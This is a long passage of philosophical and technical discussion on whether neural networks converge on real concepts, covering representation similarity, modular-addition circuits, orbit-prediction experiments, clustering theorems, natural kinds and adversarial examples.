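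Training methods could also be a common cause. Many networks learn by pulling matching examples together and spreading the rest apart, which may give their spaces a similar overall shape. The shuffling test by Gröger and colleagues largely rules this out as the explanation for the neighbour scores. Shuffling the captions leaves the shape of both spaces unchanged, so any agreement that disappears after shuffling must depend on the particular items. The test can't rule out that all the networks represent some features of those items more strongly than others. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware.

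Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so models would disagree about half as much on a word four times as common. Errors shrink the same way when one averages more measurements, which suggests that the models are all estimating something stable. It could be a fact about the things the words name, or just about how people use the words.

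### The case of colour

Huh and colleagues use colour as an example of convergence on real data. Language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours, with similar ones near each other. The researchers obtained roughly the same arrangement from photographs by recording which colours tend to occur together in the pixels.

Which colours look alike to people depends partly on human eyes. Most people have three types of colour receptor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. A creature with other receptors could tell those lights apart, and might find different colours similar. The networks therefore agree with each other and with people about similarities that would probably be different if human eyes were different.

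Engineers design cameras for human viewers, so photographs are not an independent check on this. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, an ordinary photograph records only the light people can see, with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, and file compression discards details that people tend not to notice. A network trained on such pictures therefore learns from data that human eyesight has shaped, even if no one labels the pictures.

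Colour similarity is still not arbitrary. The colours of neighbouring pixels depend on how light falls on real surfaces, and a person can be wrong about whether two paints match. Smell is similar. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which a program given only the chemical properties of molecules predicted how people would describe the molecules' smell, scoring 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The similarities people perceive can therefore follow differences in the world and still depend on the senses that detect them.

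Networks can converge on colour, which is relative to an observer, so convergence alone can't show that a concept is independent of minds. But other shared concepts may not be relative in this way. Dogs differ from cars in their shape, sound, movement and chemistry, and a creature with senses very different from ours could detect some of these differences.

### What the shared patterns stand for

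Even if the networks agreed perfectly, their agreement would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains this with the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories of the mind. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person has not mistaken the horse for a dog. A theory that counts this as a mistake has to explain why the state stands only for dogs.

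The same problem arises for the unit $h_1$ in the toy network, which could stand for being a mammal or for having fur. Two networks that both compute $h_1$ agree completely, and every score based on similarities is the same whichever property the unit stands for, however many animals the researchers test.

Landau and Keren suggest that the inflated scores Gröger and colleagues corrected are a practical consequence of this problem. But the two problems differ, because a larger sample reduces chance agreement between wide networks without settling whether $h_1$ stands for mammals or for furry things.

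Some philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state's content depends on its function. In the classical versions, a state stands for dogs if it evolved to help an animal respond to dogs. Donald Davidson's story of Swampman raises a difficulty for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on this view its thoughts aren't about anything. The same would apply to a network, which has no evolutionary history either.

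The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that functions can arise from learning and design as well as evolution. Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from success and failure. Similarly, training might give content to a network's states. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to find out which states help a network succeed at a task, and how later parts of the network use them.

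If Shea is right, two networks could have the same pattern of similarities and still represent different things, because what the pattern represents would depend on the task. For example, $h_1$ might represent being furry in a network that sorts pelts for a furrier, and being a mammal in a zoologist's network.

Landau and Keren also describe a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. Huh and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, without further physical meaning. The modest version largely avoids the disjunction problem, since networks can share statistics regardless of what their states represent. But it gives little support to the idea that networks have discovered divisions that exist independently of their data.

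### Shared practice and convergent realism

*Reality and Practice* explains the convergence differently, drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. It accepts the experimental results and the mathematics, but argues that neither requires anything Platonic, because both concern only relations between observations. In Wittgenstein's example, the things we call games have no single feature in common, but resemble each other in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. On this account, a category is a useful way of summarising experience, and what people do with words and things connects language with vision. Networks converge on the way people use words and things at a particular time, and would converge on something different if those practices changed.

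This account fits the case of penguins in zoos well. It is harder to distinguish from realism where practice has little room to vary, and *Reality and Practice* accepts that physical constraints limit what people do. People could decide to count fewer activities as games, but no change of custom would make ice and fire occur together as often as ice and snow. If the account is right, models trained on texts from different decades should differ most about things whose use has changed and agree most where physical constraints are tightest. A realist would expect much the same result, so the two views may differ mainly over how many concepts depend on custom and how many are fixed by physical constraints.

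Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. Its defenders argue that the success of science would be very surprising if its theories were not at least roughly true. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that many successful theories were wrong about what exists. For example, physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and light as waves in an ether that filled space. Some realists reply that such theories were right about structure, since physicists kept the equations for the reflection of light after they gave up the ether.

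That reply suits the Platonic hypothesis, because similarity scores also compare structure. But agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different methods and data. When physicists had all learned about caloric from the same books, their agreement did not make its existence more likely. Agreement among networks that learn from the same texts is similarly weak evidence. The argument from success is also weaker if recent language models have become more capable without agreeing more with vision models, as Koepke and colleagues found.

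### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one possible cause of agreement and keeping the others the same. They could test the influence of human eyes by training networks on recordings from ultraviolet cameras or sonar, without human labels, and comparing them with ordinary vision models. The two groups should differ in which colours they represent as similar. If the new networks still separated animals from vehicles, that distinction would depend less on human senses than colour does.

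Changing how scenes are selected would test whether photographers' choices contribute to the agreement between networks. If one network learned from pictures people chose to take, and another from pictures cameras took at random times and places, any similarities between them could not come from people's taste in subjects.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing networks trained on data from different languages and cultures, and comparing human-made data with recordings from other species. They describe some evidence of the second kind, from an experiment that used the same 92 pictures of objects to compare human brain activity with the activity of cells in the macaque visual system. Pictures that produced similar responses in one species tended to do so in the other, from about 66 to 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Macaques don't read or write, so human language can't be the reason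 for this agreement. But it could still reflect our shared ancestry, our similar eyes, or the fact that people chose the pictures.

Ramidi and Scharp also propose simulated worlds, in which researchers set the underlying factors and generate images, sounds and descriptions from them. The researchers could add noise to one kind of data, or remove part of it, and see how the agreement changes. They could also check whether the structure the networks share is the one that produced the data, which is possible only when the structure that produced the data is already known.

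## Whether networks find the right concepts where these are known

People understood arithmetic, planetary motion and the rules of board games before anyone built a neural network, so researchers can train a network on one of these subjects and compare what it learns with the known answer. This test is more demanding than checking whether two networks agree, since both can make the same mistake, but it works only for subjects that people already understand.

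### Adding on a circle

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12. Numbers that wrap round like this can be placed on a circle. On a clock face each hour takes up 30°, so 3 lies at 90° and 4 at 120°. Adding the angles gives 210°, which is where 7 lies. Addition modulo 12 has this circular structure even without a clock, because adding 1 to any number twelve times leads back to the same number.

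Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 59. Each number started with a random vector, and the training examples contained only pairs of numbers and their sums. After training, the vectors usually formed circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that seemed to add angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. If two numbers lie at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the network has to multiply their coordinates:

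$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Other networks seemed to average the two points, which requires no such multiplication. The midpoint between 3 and 4 lies in the direction 105°, and doubling that gives 210°, the position of 7. But 9 + 10 is also 7 modulo 12, and the midpoint between 9 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, at 285°. Doubling 285° gives 570°, which is 210° after a full turn. The network therefore has to give the same answer for opposite directions. The method is called the Pizza because this is like cutting the circle into slices and pairing each slice with the one across from it.

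| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction doubled | Sum modulo 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 105° | 0.97 | 210° | 7 |
| 9 and 10 | 285° | 0.97 | 570°, or 210° | 7 |
| 2 and 5 | 105° | 0.71 | 210° | 7 |
| 1 and 7 | None | 0 | None | 8 |
| 2 and 8 | None | 0 | None | 10 |

The Pizza fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because all their midpoints fall at the centre whatever their sums. If a possible answer lies at the angle $\gamma$, the two methods give it these scores:

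$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensated by using several circles with different spacings. An averaging network got 91.4 per cent of sums right with three circles but 32.8 per cent when the researchers left it with only one.

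The method seemed to depend on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each piece of the input contributes. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a Clock, while one with attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally behaved like a Pizza. With only a single circle kept, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Both networks had found the circle, but the small difference in design appeared to change how they used it.

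### Which circle, and which group

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the turns and flips of a regular polygon or addition modulo 12. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed one algorithm for groups in general and found that networks used different parts to carry it out from run to run. In four runs on addition modulo 113, each network used three or four of the 56 possible circles, and only one circle appeared in more than one run. All four networks had almost no error on new sums.

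Runs can differ in these ways and still find the structure. Suppose a clock face had 150° between consecutive numbers instead of 30°. Then 3 would lie at 450°, or 90°, and 4 at 600°, or 240°. These angles add up to 330°, which is where 7 would lie, so addition works as well on the new clock as on the old one. A spacing of 60° wouldn't work on its own, because 1 and 7 would land on the same point, but with a prime number such as 113 every spacing keeps the numbers apart. The arithmetic determines that the numbers fit on a circle, but it doesn't favor any one of these circles.

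The evidence for the general algorithm is weaker for more complicated groups. In the runs on addition modulo 113, the algorithm accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs. In three runs on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon, it accounted for only 46 to 68 per cent, although those networks also made almost no errors.

### Whether the two methods share a geometry

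Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both approximate a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In one of the original Pizza networks, a group of neurons responded to numbers about four apart. One such group leaves many candidates for the number, but combining several groups with different spacings leaves only one.

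Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the networks share the shape of their internal representations. They start from a formula that fits most neurons in the first layer after attention:

$$N = \cos(\alpha+\phi_1) + \cos(\beta+\phi_2).$$

The shifts $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ differ from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts within each neuron are equal, we can write $\phi$ for both and expand the formula:

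$$N = (\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)\cos\phi - (\sin\alpha+\sin\beta)\sin\phi.$$

The sums in brackets are the same for every neuron that uses this circle, so together the neurons carry only two numbers about a pair, which are twice the coordinates of its midpoint. Plotting all the pairs fills a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons carry four numbers, which give both positions separately. The pairs then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number being added.

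In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published as a Clock and a Pizza, two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in a group of first-layer neurons, so both networks contained the disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts were distributed almost identically in the two kinds of transformer. A simpler network produced the torus when it received the vectors for the two input numbers side by side rather than added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the original Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

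This is strong evidence against a difference in the first layer, but the case for two algorithms also rested on the networks' outputs. The score of the right answer depended much less on the gap between the two numbers in the supposed Clock than in the Pizza. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, the supposed Clock reached 0.85 and the Pizza 0.17. Networks with similar first layers can still differ in later steps. The two papers that argue for a common method share several authors, so they aren't independent checks on each other.

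Whether the disc and the torus count as one geometry is also a matter of definition. Adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc as a simplified version of the torus. But this addition loses information, since the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Each number's position on a circle is a safer candidate for a shared concept, because both descriptions include it and it reflects how the numbers add.

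### From Kepler to Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law covers falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't.

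In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's concepts. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates, and trained a transformer to predict the next coordinates. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

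Vafa and colleagues then studied the network's inductive bias, which is how a learner generalises when the examples leave the answer open, as when it extends "green" and not "grue" to new emeralds. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next, so a learner with his concepts should generalise according to these variables. They made 100 small data sets, each containing 100 examples of some simple quantity calculated from the variables. They then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) on each set separately and looked at its answers for new orbits. It often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

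The network also did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. They used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. This produced a different law for each of five samples of predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance, and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. When they applied symbolic regression to the predictions of a comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

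The negative result is stronger because the network was given the true force at two moments in every test orbit, which made the task easier. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to infer how the force varied with distance. But the five formulas are weaker evidence that the network had learned five laws. They came from different random samples of one fine-tuned network's predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for one may return a different formula for each sample.

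### Objections to the orbit experiment

Fine-tuning may damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the solar-system experiment with a probe that leaves the network unchanged. For the inner planets, the probe's force predictions had a correlation above 0.85 with the true forces, compared with about zero for the fine-tuned network. In some cases fine-tuning reversed the predicted force, so that the sun pushed the planet away.

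This weakens the claim that the original network contained nothing like force, but it doesn't show that the network used force to make its predictions. For a given planet and sun, the force depends only on where the planet is, so any network that tracks the planet's position contains the information needed to calculate it. The probe may have done part of that calculation.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, instead blame the way the original experiment represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn from the orbits which bins were close together. After training, the best straight direction through the vectors accounted for only 86 per cent of the variation in position,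 which is too little for working out precise distances.

In a simpler test on waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map of positions grew roughly as

$$D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of data and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. More data can therefore make up for an awkward representation, though in larger tests the gains slowed. If this diagnosis is right, the network failed partly because its designers had removed the information about which positions were neighbours.

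One objection is that the network had learned the force and fine-tuning erased it. The other is that the coordinates stopped the network from learning it properly. These are hard to reconcile, but both could be partly true, since even a rough map gives the direction of the sun and some idea of its distance.

### Two correct descriptions of an orbit

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates, with some random noise to stop small errors from building up. They then varied the number of earlier positions that the network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because the change between them gives the velocity and the latest position gives the force. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

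$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}} - \frac{GM\,r_{\text{now}}}{\lVert r_{\text{now}}\rVert^3}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun and the positions are measured from it. For example, take units in which $GM = 1$, as in their simulations, and a time step of 0.2. A planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would reach (1.02, 0.20). The last term pulls it back by 0.04 to (0.98, 0.20), which is on the circle again.

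A network that is given many positions can instead work out the ellipse they lie on and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. The probes suggest that the networks switched to this method.

| Variation recovered by a linear probe | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 99.9% | About 90% |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | About 90% | 99.8% |

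In these simulations, with one planet and a fixed sun, the planets move in ellipses, so Kepler's concepts and Newton's are both correct and the data can't rule out either. Liu and colleagues nevertheless regard Newton's concepts as the goal and call a network that fits ellipses a curve-fitter. The networks that saw more positions made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's concepts here.

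Newton's concepts have a better claim to be privileged because they apply to many other motions, none of which were in the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better on unfamiliar cases. In the conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, they say their built-in assumptions needn't contain much knowledge of the law. Yet they chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier system that also recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, and its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

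### Physics learners compared with each other

Even a complete theory of a motion can have an equally good rival. Physicists can describe a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ by its Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, or by its Hamiltonian, which here is the total energy:

$$L = \tfrac12 m v^2 - \tfrac12 k x^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 k x^2.$$

Here $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $p$ the momentum. The standard rules for a Lagrangian give $m\,dv/dt = -kx$, and the standard rules for a Hamiltonian give $dx/dt = p/m$ and $dp/dt = -kx$. Since $p = mv$, both describe the same motion, and no observation of the spring could favour one description over the other.

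Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many networks on mechanics problems, with different random seeds, and compared the theories they learned. The theories tended to converge as the training covered more physical systems, although the networks sometimes formed groups with different theories. On textbook problems, the networks tended to learn either a complete Lagrangian description or a complete Hamiltonian one. On less standard problems, the Lagrangian description still worked, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it is the only accurate family of theories in the range they considered.

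The variety of the data thus seems to matter as well as the amount. Another million observations of the spring would fit both theories, while observations of a different kind of system might fit only one. But Fu and colleagues describe their learners as Hamiltonian–Lagrangian neural networks, so the design already favoured Hamiltonian and Lagrangian theories. The convergence is good evidence about which of the available theories suits the data, but much weaker evidence that a learner designed to favour other kinds of theory would arrive at the same one.

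### AlphaZero's chess concepts

A chess network may encode knowledge that the people who examine it lack. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by training only on games against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

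With only four players, practice or chance may explain some of the improvement. If the players did learn the concepts, the concepts don't depend on the particular internal states AlphaZero uses to represent them, since a human brain can also use them to group positions. But the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, so their agreement with it isn't independent. It would be better evidence if a separately trained program grouped the same positions together.

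The improvement suggests that the concepts are useful for playing chess, and usefulness in chess is partly objective. The rules and the position determine whether one side can force a win, even if no player or program can find it. A concept that picked out winning positions would therefore match a fact that doesn't depend on any learner. But nobody can yet calculate the result of most positions with certainty, and AlphaZero trained against itself, so its concepts might also reflect that kind of opponent.

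These facts about winning also depend on rules that people made up and a goal that players adopt. In some variants of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. A concept that groups strong attacking positions together would be a poor guide in those variants, even with the same pieces on the same board. Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to people can show that the concepts help people win at ordinary chess, but not that they would be good for any other aim.

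### What the objective requires

Networks are more likely to find a known structure when they can't do well at their training task without it. A network would struggle to get new sums modulo 59 right without something like the circle, but it can predict orbits without calculating a force. Vafa and colleagues tested this idea on two simpler tasks where they knew exactly what the training objective required.

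The networks learned to predict the next move in two tasks. In the first, something moves one step at a time along a row of five positions, or stays where it is. It can't go left from position 1 or right from position 5, but from positions 2, 3 and 4 every move is allowed. The second task used the board game Othello, where two quite different boards can allow exactly the same next moves. In the five-position task, the networks' top choice was always legal.

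Vafa and colleagues then gave the positions or boards random labels, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and measured how well they distinguished different states, on a scale where a perfect learner scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network they tested showed this pattern in both tasks. Another network, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks apparently grouped boards partly by what they had needed to know to predict the next move.

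That grouping is a correct concept for the training task, since the boards do allow the same moves, but a poor one for some other tasks. The networks must also have kept more than the current legal moves, because predicting later moves depends on where the pieces are. Legal moves alone don't generally reveal which player has more pieces on the board, yet a transformer trained on Othello games learned to tell with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch. So a network can retain much of the true structure and still generalise by the similarities that mattered in its old task when it has only a few examples of a new one.

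## Natural kinds, artefacts and the purposes of the classifier

Researchers could check a network's sums and orbits against a known answer, but most learned categories have none. If a program sorts tumours into four groups, for example, there may be no established list of types to compare them with. Researchers then have to look for other signs that a group is a natural kind. Philosophers disagree about what those signs are and about whether being a natural kind depends on anyone's purposes.

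### Kinds as clusters of properties

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts natural kinds with the class of things that are both round and green, which includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Someone who learns that a thing belongs to this class learns only that it is round and green, whereas someone who learns that an animal is a cat can infer a good deal about its teeth, diet and offspring.

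The American philosopher Richard Boyd explains this difference by what causes the shared properties. Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* summarises Boyd's suggestion that a natural kind is a group whose members have a cluster of properties that sustain or stabilise one another. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Among cats, for example, inheritance keeps whiskers, claws and a taste for meat together. No single property is essential, so a hairless cat is still a cat.

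Boyd's account gives a better test of unity than measuring how strongly properties vary together. Birds chosen by coin toss scored about as well on that measure as birds in general. But whatever fits a bird's beak to its diet works the same way in the birds that weren't chosen, so no difference in causes separates the two groups. "Barbarian" fails Boyd's test for a similar reason, because no process kept all non-Greeks alike while leaving out the Greeks.

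Researchers can test a learned category by asking whether its members share properties that weren't used to form it, and whether the process that produces those properties applies to roughly the same things as the category. In the toy network for animals, these tests give a reason to prefer *mammal* to *furry*. Descent from common ancestors gives mammals milk and warm blood as well as fur, and dolphins have the first two without the fur. The tests don't show which of the two categories the unit $h_1$ represents. Researchers also can't run them on the network's activations, which record at most that some properties occur together. Finding out why they do usually takes experiments on the animals.

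The test also leaves some choice about where to draw boundaries. Common descent connects all cats, but it also connects all mammals and all vertebrates, so Boyd's account allows kinds within kinds and doesn't single out one level. Franklin-Hall points out that Boyd also describes natural kinds as the groups that let scientists fit their classifications and explanations to the causes in the world. This description allows for kinds in physics or chemistry that aren't property clusters. It also makes kinds depend partly on scientific practice, because scientists with other projects might have needed other groups.

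### Why no clustering rule is ideal

If natural kinds are clusters of properties, a program that looks for clusters might find them. A clustering algorithm divides unlabelled items into groups whose members lie close together. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, $k$, and the program places $k$ centres so that the items lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. Hierarchical methods produce groups within groups, and the analyst decides which level to use.

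The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no clustering rule can meet three requirements that each seem reasonable. His proof treats a rule as a function $f$ that takes the distances $d$ between items and returns a grouping. One requirement is scale invariance,

$$f(\alpha d) = f(d) \quad\text{for every } \alpha > 0,$$

so that switching from feet to metres doesn't change the groups. Another is richness, which means that for every possible grouping, there are some distances that make the rule return it. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink or stay as they are, and distances between groups grow or stay as they are.

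Five points on a line, at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 10, show how simple rules fail.

| Rule | Original groups | Change | New groups | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join points less than 1.5 apart | {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {10} | Halve all distances | {0, 0.5, 1.5, 2}, {5} | Scale invariance |
| Join points closer than 15% of the greatest distance | {0, 1}, {3, 4}, {10} | Move the last point to 20 | {0, 1, 3, 4}, {20} | Consistency |
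| Cut the widest gap to make two groups | {0, 1, 3, 4}, {10} | None | Never more or fewer than two | Richness |

With the fixed threshold, halving the distances shrinks the gap between 1 and 3 from 2 to 1, so the first four points merge. With the relative threshold, moving the last point farther away raises the limit from 1.5 to 3, which also merges them. Kleinberg allows any positive distances, including ones that points on a line couldn't have, and under that assumption each of these rules breaks only one requirement.

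To prove the theorem, suppose a rule for two or more items meets all three requirements. By richness, the rule puts every item in its own group for some distances $d_1$ and all the items in one group for other distances $d_2$. We can multiply $d_2$ by a number large enough to make every distance greater than the corresponding one in $d_1$. By scale invariance, the rule still returns one group. But we can also get these distances from $d_1$ by moving its separate groups further apart, so by consistency the rule must still put every item in its own group. This is a contradiction, so no rule can meet all three requirements.

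In *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, Li (2022) asks whether the theorem counts against the view that natural kinds exist independently of human interests. The theorem rules out a perfect general rule, but it doesn't show that every grouping is arbitrary. Analysts can also have good reasons to give up one of the requirements. For example, a biologist who knows how much DNA typically differs between members of a species can use a fixed threshold. Consistency is a doubtful requirement anyway. Suppose a rule puts points at 0, 1, 3 and 4 in one group and a fifth point in another. The point at 0 then moves until it nearly touches the one at 1, and the point at 4 moves until it nearly touches the one at 3, while the fifth point moves further away. Many people would now see two tight pairs, but consistency requires the rule to keep them in one group.

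Kleinberg's theorem takes the distances between objects as given. Choosing those distances is a further problem, because the ugly duckling theorem shows that any two different things are as alike as any other two unless some properties count for more than others.

### Whether clustering can identify natural kinds

Watson (2023), in *On the Philosophy of Unsupervised Learning*, claims that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms, "or something very much like them". He compares the centre of a k-means cluster to a Platonic ideal. He doesn't think any single clustering is correct, since groupings at different levels of detail can each be the right answer to a different question.

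Sterkenburg (2023), in *Commentary on David Watson*, objects that clustering algorithms have no clear criteria of success and no theorems to guarantee it. Clustering uses no labels, so its results can't be marked right or wrong in the way that a program's label for a new picture can. Sterkenburg also argues that the result depends mainly on how the analyst chooses to measure distance. If the members of each kind already lie close together on the chosen measure, the program can be expected to find those kinds.

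Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, describes Watson's *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary* (2023). Watson agrees that many algorithms produce far-fetched groups, and claims only that some can identify some natural kinds. He counts the choice of distance measure as part of the algorithm. Supervised learning needs similar choices, such as which errors to minimise, and he thinks little would remain of the idea of an algorithm without them. He also thinks analysts can test success by checking whether the clusters are stable across random samples of the data and whether they carry over to new data.

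Mollema finds Sterkenburg's criticism too severe, because an imperfect method can still help scientists approximate natural kinds. But he also thinks Watson exaggerates how neatly people divide up the world. People didn't arrive at the word "water" by clustering samples of H₂O, for example, and they use it for many liquids that contain a lot of other things. He adds that the phrase "or something very much like them" lets almost any mental process that resembles clustering count in favour of the claim.

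HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?* suggests the more modest claim that some algorithms construct clusters, which someone else then has to identify with kinds. Watson himself mentions one such further step, checking whether the subtypes a program finds differ in survival. A difference would be good evidence in Boyd's sense if survival played no part in forming the clusters. Stability across samples is weaker evidence. If half the scans in a study came from one hospital's machine and half from another's, a program might find the same two clusters in every sample because they corresponded to the machines rather than to diseases.

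Sterkenburg is therefore right that no clustering method guarantees that its groups are natural kinds. But a doctor doesn't need a general guarantee if one set of clusters predicts survival in new patients. The algorithm suggested those clusters, and the new patients' outcomes are the evidence that they are natural kinds.

### Predictive features that people can't see

People can usually judge whether a cluster of animals makes sense, but networks also use features that people can't recognise. In a well-known example, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Such pictures are called adversarial examples.

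Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes how researchers' explanation of adversarial examples changed. Researchers first assumed that each network had learned accidental patterns in its own training pictures. But pictures made to fool one network often fooled others with different architectures and training data, and even produced the same wrong labels.

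In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported two results that suggested why. Networks trained only on adversarial pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people, still did well on ordinary photographs. When the researchers instead removed the fragile patterns that such pictures exploit from a set of training pictures, networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate. The patterns therefore seem to occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what is in them. Other research groups examined these findings in a published discussion later that year, and Buckner reports that even the initial sceptics replicated and largely extended them.

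Gabriel Goh, a contributor to the discussion, distinguished two ways such patterns could arise. Some useful features may be combinations of many weak ones, each of no use by itself. Others may mix a feature people could recognise with one that predicts nothing. Buckner sees little reason for science to keep the mixed features, since the recognisable feature predicts the same things better. The combinations might be worth keeping as textures that people can't see.

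A pattern that helps to predict what is in new photographs isn't mere noise. Buckner argues that it may be either a real property that people can't perceive or an artefact of the processing method. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A lens flare in a photograph, however, is an artefact. It is useful for working out where the light came from and how bright it was, but nothing in the scene looks like the flare, whose appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light.

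Buckner adds an example from his own life. While he lived in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest on his cycling route gave him migraine auras, jagged shapes that spread across the field of vision. Because he had them nowhere else in the country, an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

These cases show that Boyd's test needs a restriction. Lens flares share a cluster of properties that the laws of optics hold together, so they may well form a kind of mark on photographs, but they don't form a kind of thing in front of the camera. A learned category is a natural kind of animal or disease only if the process that unites its members operates in the animals or diseases, and not only in the instrument or the network.

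Buckner suggests several ways to detect artefacts. Researchers can study which design choices produce which features, as they did when they traced chequerboard patterns in generated pictures to one step in the processing. They can also look for the same feature with very different methods, as a photographer could check for lens flare by using a pinhole camera, which has no lens. Adversarial pictures fool many networks, but this is only limited evidence that the features involved are not artefacts, because the networks may have been too similar.

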